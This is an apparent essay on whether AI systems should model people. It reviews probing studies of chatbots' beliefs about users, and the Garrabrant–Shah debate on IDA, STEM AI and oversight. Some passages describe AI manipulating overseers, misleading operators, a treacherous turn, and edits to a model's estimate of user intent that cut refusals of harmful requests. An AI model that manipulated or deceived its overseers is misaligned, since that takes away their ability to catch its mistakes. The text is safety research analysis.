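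| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence: probe accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Added sentence: successful interventions | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Last message: probe accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Last message: successful interventions | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The interventions show that the chatbot uses the information it carries about the user. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

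The probes trained on the added sentence were slightly better at reading traits but worse at changing the answers. So the activations that best reveal a trait may not be the ones that most affect behaviour, and probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much a system uses the information it represents.

The probes were less accurate with real people. In conversations with 19 participants, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time after six turns. One man noticed that the dashboard classified him as female and that the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the probe's mistake apparently still reflected how the chatbot was treating him.

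In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that the synthetic conversations mostly conveyed users' traits through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the chatbot. They built 14,000 conversations from templates that controlled what users said about themselves and which topics they mentioned, and tested three other models. All three inferred traits from stereotypical interests. For some groups, this continued even after users had stated their identity, for example when a user who had said he was male asked about clothing design. Using the probes' weights to steer the models back towards the stated identity counteracted the effect.

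Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a more serious problem with probes trained on artificial cues. They scored probes from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives every category equal weight. On Llama 3.1, a probe trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 on similar statements but 0.43 on natural conversations. Results for two other models were similar. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. For natural conversations, the correct label was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, so these scores measure how well a probe recovers the model's belief, true or not.

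Holmov and colleagues also compressed the model's estimates about a user into 128 numbers, and edited these to change one estimate at a time. In Llama, this changed 78% of answers about the chosen trait, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. But it also changed 37% of answers about other traits, so a resulting change in behaviour may come from an estimate that nobody meant to alter. In another experiment, they changed the model's estimate of a user's intentions, and it refused far fewer of the same harmful requests. Editing its estimate of the user's gender had little more effect than a random edit.

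Most of the content of these compressed representations was the same for every user. When the researchers decoded the average representation, it described a middle-income European man with good intentions, but only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. An IDA answerer with a single expert might similarly represent her as a default judge, in which case probes that look for differences between judges would find nothing.

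Asking a model what it believes about somebody is also less reliable than examining its activations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, and report that the decoders outperform asking the model directly. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it.

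These studies are good evidence that language models represent users and act on those representations. They don't show whether the models learned to do so from human text or from later feedback, because none compared the same model under different kinds of feedback.

### An experiment with four cells

Such a comparison would start with copies of one language model and train them on two tasks, with two kinds of feedback for each.

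| | Result feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problems | A program checks the final answer | An overseer rates each step before anyone checks the answer |
| Persuasion | Listeners report how far their opinions moved | An overseer rates each reply before the listener sees it |

One useful measurement is how much each copy has learned about people in general. Researchers could ask new people to judge a set of answers, then use conditional probing to measure how much the copy's activations improve predictions of their verdicts beyond what the quality of the answers predicts. They should also measure this before training and compare the results. The change could be negative, as Binz and colleagues found for post-training.

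The other measurement is how much a copy has learned about its own overseer. Researchers could train 16 copies in each cell, each with a different overseer, and ask an observer to identify each copy's overseer from its work on new problems. An observer who is always right has found log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the overseer. In the two cells with result feedback, the researchers would assign overseers but never use their ratings, so the observer should do no better than chance. A higher score would indicate a fault in the measurement.

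If Shah's guesses were right, the experiment could easily detect the tenfold increase in physics, but a 1% increase in persuasion would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. If the error falls with the square root of the sample size, reducing it from 10% to 0.5% takes 400 times as many samples. Identifying the overseer avoids this problem because it directly measures what she added, instead of subtracting one large total from another.

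If observers couldn't identify the overseers of the physics copies even with process feedback, that would be evidence, at least for the problems tested, against Shah's premise that there is no standard independent of humans for judging the steps. If they could, the copies must have picked up the overseers' own tastes. The researchers would also have to control for the amount of feedback. A solution with ten steps gets ten ratings but only one check of its answer, so process feedback could reveal more about the overseers just because there is more of it.

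No published experiment appears to fill all four cells. Silver and colleagues' Go networks come closest to the physics row, since one learned from game results and the other from human moves, but the second network learned by copying those moves, not from people's ratings of its own. Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on answers to mathematics problems with feedback on the steps, but they measured the models' errors, not what the models had learned about the graders.

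Researchers could run a simple trial with programs as overseers. They could give each program a random preference for two of eight equally good solution routes, which is 4.81 bits of information, and measure how much of it they can recover from the trained copies. If they recovered only 1 bit, a low reading for a human overseer would be weak evidence that the trained system contains little information about that person.

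## Why it matters for safety whether people are modelled

A system that can predict people is better at both helping and deceiving them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that safety researchers should put more work into AI systems that don't model people. They didn't consider their arguments decisive, and Garrabrant later thought a different argument was stronger.

### Judging a design by how it looks

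Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from an invented city, then from much stranger ones. Each time it returns a sensible-looking plan with supporting figures and arguments. The developers can't directly measure whether a plan is what people really want, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

Their approval is only as informative as their ability to reject bad plans. By Bayes' rule,

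odds that an approved plan is good = odds beforehand × P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad)

Suppose one plan in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about reviewers, its bad plans look good only by accident, perhaps 5% of the time. A good plan is then 18 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, so approval raises the odds that a plan is good from 1:9 to 2:1, and two out of three approved plans are good. If the system has learned what impresses reviewers, 90% of its bad plans might pass too. Approval then doesn't change the odds, and only one in ten approved plans is good.

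Kumar and Garrabrant call this the problem of independent audits. They compare it to an exam, which measures knowledge of a subject better if students studied the subject than if they studied past exams.

An audit isn't completely independent even if the system avoids human models, because when reviewers reject a plan, the developers change the system and try again, which also favours plans that fool reviewers. If reviewers approve 5% of bad plans, they have about an even chance of approving at least one out of 14. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because developers make such changes far less often than training does.

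Shah agreed that the risk increases when audits are less independent, but thought it mattered far more to build a system that aims at the right thing. If knowing about people raised the share of good plans from 10% to 70%, the city would do slightly better with that system than with one that knew nothing about people, even if approval were no evidence that a plan was good. But the developers would have to take the 70% on trust, because they couldn't check it by looking at the plans.

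### Faults in a system that knows people

Modelling humans may also make programming errors more harmful. If a sign error reverses the goal of a Go program, the program tries to lose at Go. If the goal describes human welfare, the same error could produce a system that tries to make people miserable.

OpenAI made a sign error of this kind while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the reward, which by itself would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the penalty for drifting from ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluently. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed only after it had finished.

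The ratings showed what people disliked, and the bug trained the model to produce it. But OpenAI could discard the model. Such an error would be catastrophic if developers built a powerful optimiser and gave it a mathematical goal that nobody could correct afterwards, but Shah doubted that scenario.

He did accept the argument about manipulation. A faulty system might try to break into other computers, hide what it is doing or mislead its operators, and all of this is easier if it can predict people's mistakes.

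*Thoughts on Human Models* raises other concerns that Shah found weaker. For example, someone could threaten people to extort concessions from a system that cares about them. Shah replied that he would still prefer such a system to one that doesn't care about people. A detailed model of a person might also be able to suffer. Shah thought people would soon stop such suffering if AI systems were otherwise doing what we wanted.

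### Telling honest modelling from manipulation

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that he had no hope that overseers could tell, even after 20 years of serious work, whether a system was modelling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. He thought they might in that time learn to tell whether a system was reasoning about physics or about people.

Suppose a system predicts that a page of flood statistics will put a planner off design A, and replaces the page with one sentence. It might do this because the statistics would alarm her more than the risk justifies, or because it is steering her towards A. An overseer who inspects the system could find the same prediction and the same edit in both cases. But if the system's only job is to calculate the water pressure on a tunnel, it doesn't need to predict the planner's reaction. An overseer who finds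 such a prediction can stop the system without working out why it made it.

So the boundary can be crude, as long as it excludes all the dangerous behaviour and includes enough useful behaviour, such as designing better transistors or scanning technology. Garrabrant accepted that it would also exclude a lot of harmless reasoning about people.

The boundary might also have to exclude reasoning about agents in general. A system with no knowledge of humans could still infer that somebody was running it and try to influence that person. Garrabrant found this less worrying than reasoning about people, but still worrying, and he didn't know whether a very powerful system could avoid it. If it couldn't, many plans of this kind would fail. Shah agreed that anyone taking this approach should probably exclude agency too.

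IDA's own incentives to manipulate depend on a detail of its training. X's answers can get closer to those that the expert, H, reaches with its help either because X learns to give the same answers or because the copies of X that assist her make her answers easier to predict. For example, if the copies always report that two transit designs differ only in cost, she will always choose the cheaper one.

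In an online exchange with Shah before the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant noted that IDA doesn't directly reward the copies for influencing H, because each training step treats H's answer as fixed and adjusts X to match it. He thought some pressure to influence her might build up over many rounds, but perhaps much less than direct reward would create. He was still concerned that X has to predict H on a wide range of questions, which he considered very similar to learning how to manipulate her.

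This may explain why he felt that process feedback on a marketing task would bring the system closer to manipulation, even though he agreed with Shah that it would add very little information about people. He didn't give his reason, but one possible reason is that the extra information is about the overseer. Knowing about customers helps a marketing system influence them, but knowing even a little about its overseer helps it get its work past the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

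### What oversight protects against

Garrabrant acknowledged that a system might work in an alien way that is hard to understand if it discovers general reasoning by something like an evolutionary search instead of learning it from people. Shah described the same risk as a lack of process feedback, which leaves the system free to reason in wild ways. Garrabrant said that, described this way, it might be the larger risk.

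He and Shah agreed that the two approaches have different kinds of risk. A science-only system may reason in ways that nobody supervised or understands. A system that learned from human overseers may reason in more familiar ways, but the overseers may be unable to tell when it is manipulating them. A developer who reduces one risk may increase the other.

Shah thought a science-only system would be the safer of the two if it were only somewhat smarter than people. Such a system would struggle to carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can resist control, because it would need a model of the people it had to outwit.

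He found the science-only system much more frightening at capabilities far above human level. If it has goals of its own, it will probably have a use for more resources, and so a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn against them. He thought that with IDA, developers could at least hope to have taught the system to actually try to help.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that if a system can improve itself quickly, no operator can reduce its intelligence faster than it grows, so containment has to be in place beforehand.

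Developers would also have to show that the system's ignorance will last. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "knowledge-limited" claims among those a safety case can use. One example is the claim that a system cannot retrieve or deduce information outside an approved knowledge base. Developers can prevent retrieval by cutting off access. Deduction is harder to rule out, especially as the system gets smarter, which is Shah's concern.

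Garrabrant didn't want to rely on science-only systems forever. As an illustration, he described a plan he called silly, which was to use one to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanning, then run a literal HCH, the tree of people that IDA only approximates. He thought a literal HCH would be much safer than IDA. Human values would come from the scanned people, so the science-only system would never need to learn them. Shah didn't object to postponing the problem, but he doubted that the approach would get far enough.

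### STEM AI

In 2020, Hubinger called the science-only approach "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within them.

Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would be malign, because almost any goal gives a powerful system reasons to act against people. He thinks a STEM AI might still be safe in practice if developers can prevent this kind of optimisation from arising. Leaving out human models could help, since a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

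Even a system that reasons only about permitted STEM problems could create another model that reasons about forbidden ones. Developers would therefore also have to ensure that the system contains no optimiser (a part that searches for ways to achieve a goal), or that every optimiser in it is directed only at the immediate task.

Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, through advances in protein folding or nanotechnology, and might cure major illnesses. But it couldn't help researchers align later systems with human interests, because its safety depends on it never modelling people. He doesn't say this about any of the other ten proposals in his overview. A STEM AI might also make the world more dangerous by producing technology, such as faster computers, that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Developers could direct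 it towards technology that might help with alignment, such as brain emulation, but he is unsure how well that would work.

Some participants in the 2021 discussion had similar doubts. Steve Byrnes thought an AI that couldn't interact with people would be uncompetitive and seemingly unable to help much with alignment. Shah agreed that it would probably be uncompetitive, and would have bet against anyone using scientific knowledge alone to take control of AI development. Ben Pace was more hopeful and suggested that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a large strategic advantage. Joe Collman replied that power over the world wouldn't remove the danger from AI.

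Shah had raised a related problem in 2019. Any plan to change the world has to anticipate how society will react, and a system without human models can't do that. People would have to make the plans and use the system only for particular technologies. A STEM AI might design a better computer chip, for example, but people would have to buy land for the factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

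### Related proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals for safer AI also restrict what systems can do, but often for other reasons. The best-known may be Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and make inferences about it, but have no goals of its own. It would also distinguish between someone making a statement and the statement being true, since people can lie or be wrong.

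This distinction addresses the human simulator problem, in which a system reports what its judges would believe. But Scientist AI would have to model people to some extent to infer why somebody made a false statement. Its safety would therefore depend on its having no goals, and it would lack the simple boundary Garrabrant wanted.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an Engineer AI that can only design devices, including computer programs. It would supply a theory of each device, with proofs that ordinary software could check. Such a system looks closer to STEM AI, but it would still need a model of the world to prove that a device is safe to use, and enough shared understanding with its users to discuss what they want. For example, although a proof that a bridge can carry a given load need not mention people, proving that the bridge is safe requires assumptions about how people will use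 it.

Even a pure mathematics system may need someone to interpret a request. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept it, because the proof is valid. The mathematician can write the formal statement herself, so that the system doesn't have to model her intentions, but she then has to make sure the statement is the one she intended.

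Other work supports narrow systems without citing manipulation as the reason. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model trained on a single domain, such as structural analysis, is less likely to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence among its safety techniques, and gives protein folding as an example of high intelligence in a narrow domain. A protein-folding system would also avoid Garrabrant's concern about modelling people, but a narrow system for writing advertisements would not.

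*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) partly answers the objection that narrow systems are too limited to matter. As computing power grows, developers need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system still benefits from focusing on proteins. Specialised systems might therefore compete well on their own tasks. This doesn't help with tasks such as alignment research, which require knowledge of people.

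*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to STEM AI. It recommends building AI systems to work with human researchers, from first ideas to experiments, and argues that this would be faster and safer. A good research partner has to know what its colleagues understand and what they are trying to do, so this approach would give up the benefits of keeping AI ignorant of people in exchange for closer collaboration.

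STEM AI would also depart considerably from current practice. In 2021, Garrabrant suggested that AI development would look more like his approach if nobody had ever thought about safety. Shah disagreed, arguing that human feedback is much easier than writing a reward function, and Garrabrant said Shah was probably right. Developers have since built their most general systems from human text, often with human ratings, and filtering knowledge of people out of that text would be very hard.

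### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagree

Both men would prefer AI systems to work on physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Shah thought it worth steering AI towards such tasks, but considered this mostly separate from technical research. Both also thought a system that only did science would probably not be enough to make the world safe from AI.

Shah and Garrabrant disagreed most about oversight. Shah expected a system trained with IDA to learn something about people, but thought oversight would be good enough to stop it from manipulating them. Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight and about every plan he knew of, though he considered IDA among the best. He wanted researchers to study science-only systems because the risks of those systems were less well understood and might turn out to be lower.

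An invented example shows why an unlikely approach can be worth studying. Suppose IDA has a 20% chance of success. There is a 10% chance that science-only systems are workable, in which case they succeed 60% of the time, and otherwise they always fail. Their overall chance is only 6%, so IDA is the better bet. But if researchers can find out whether science-only systems are workable before anyone has to choose, the chance of success rises to

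0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

or 24%.

Shah's estimates imply a much smaller gain from research into the science-only path. He thought the IDA path was more than 100 times as likely to work, counting the whole plan and not only its risks. If IDA has a 20% chance of working, the science-only path has less than a 0.2% chance, so even perfect research into it could add less than 0.2 percentage points. The conversation made him slightly more interested in avoiding human models, because process feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but he still wouldn't have put resources into it.
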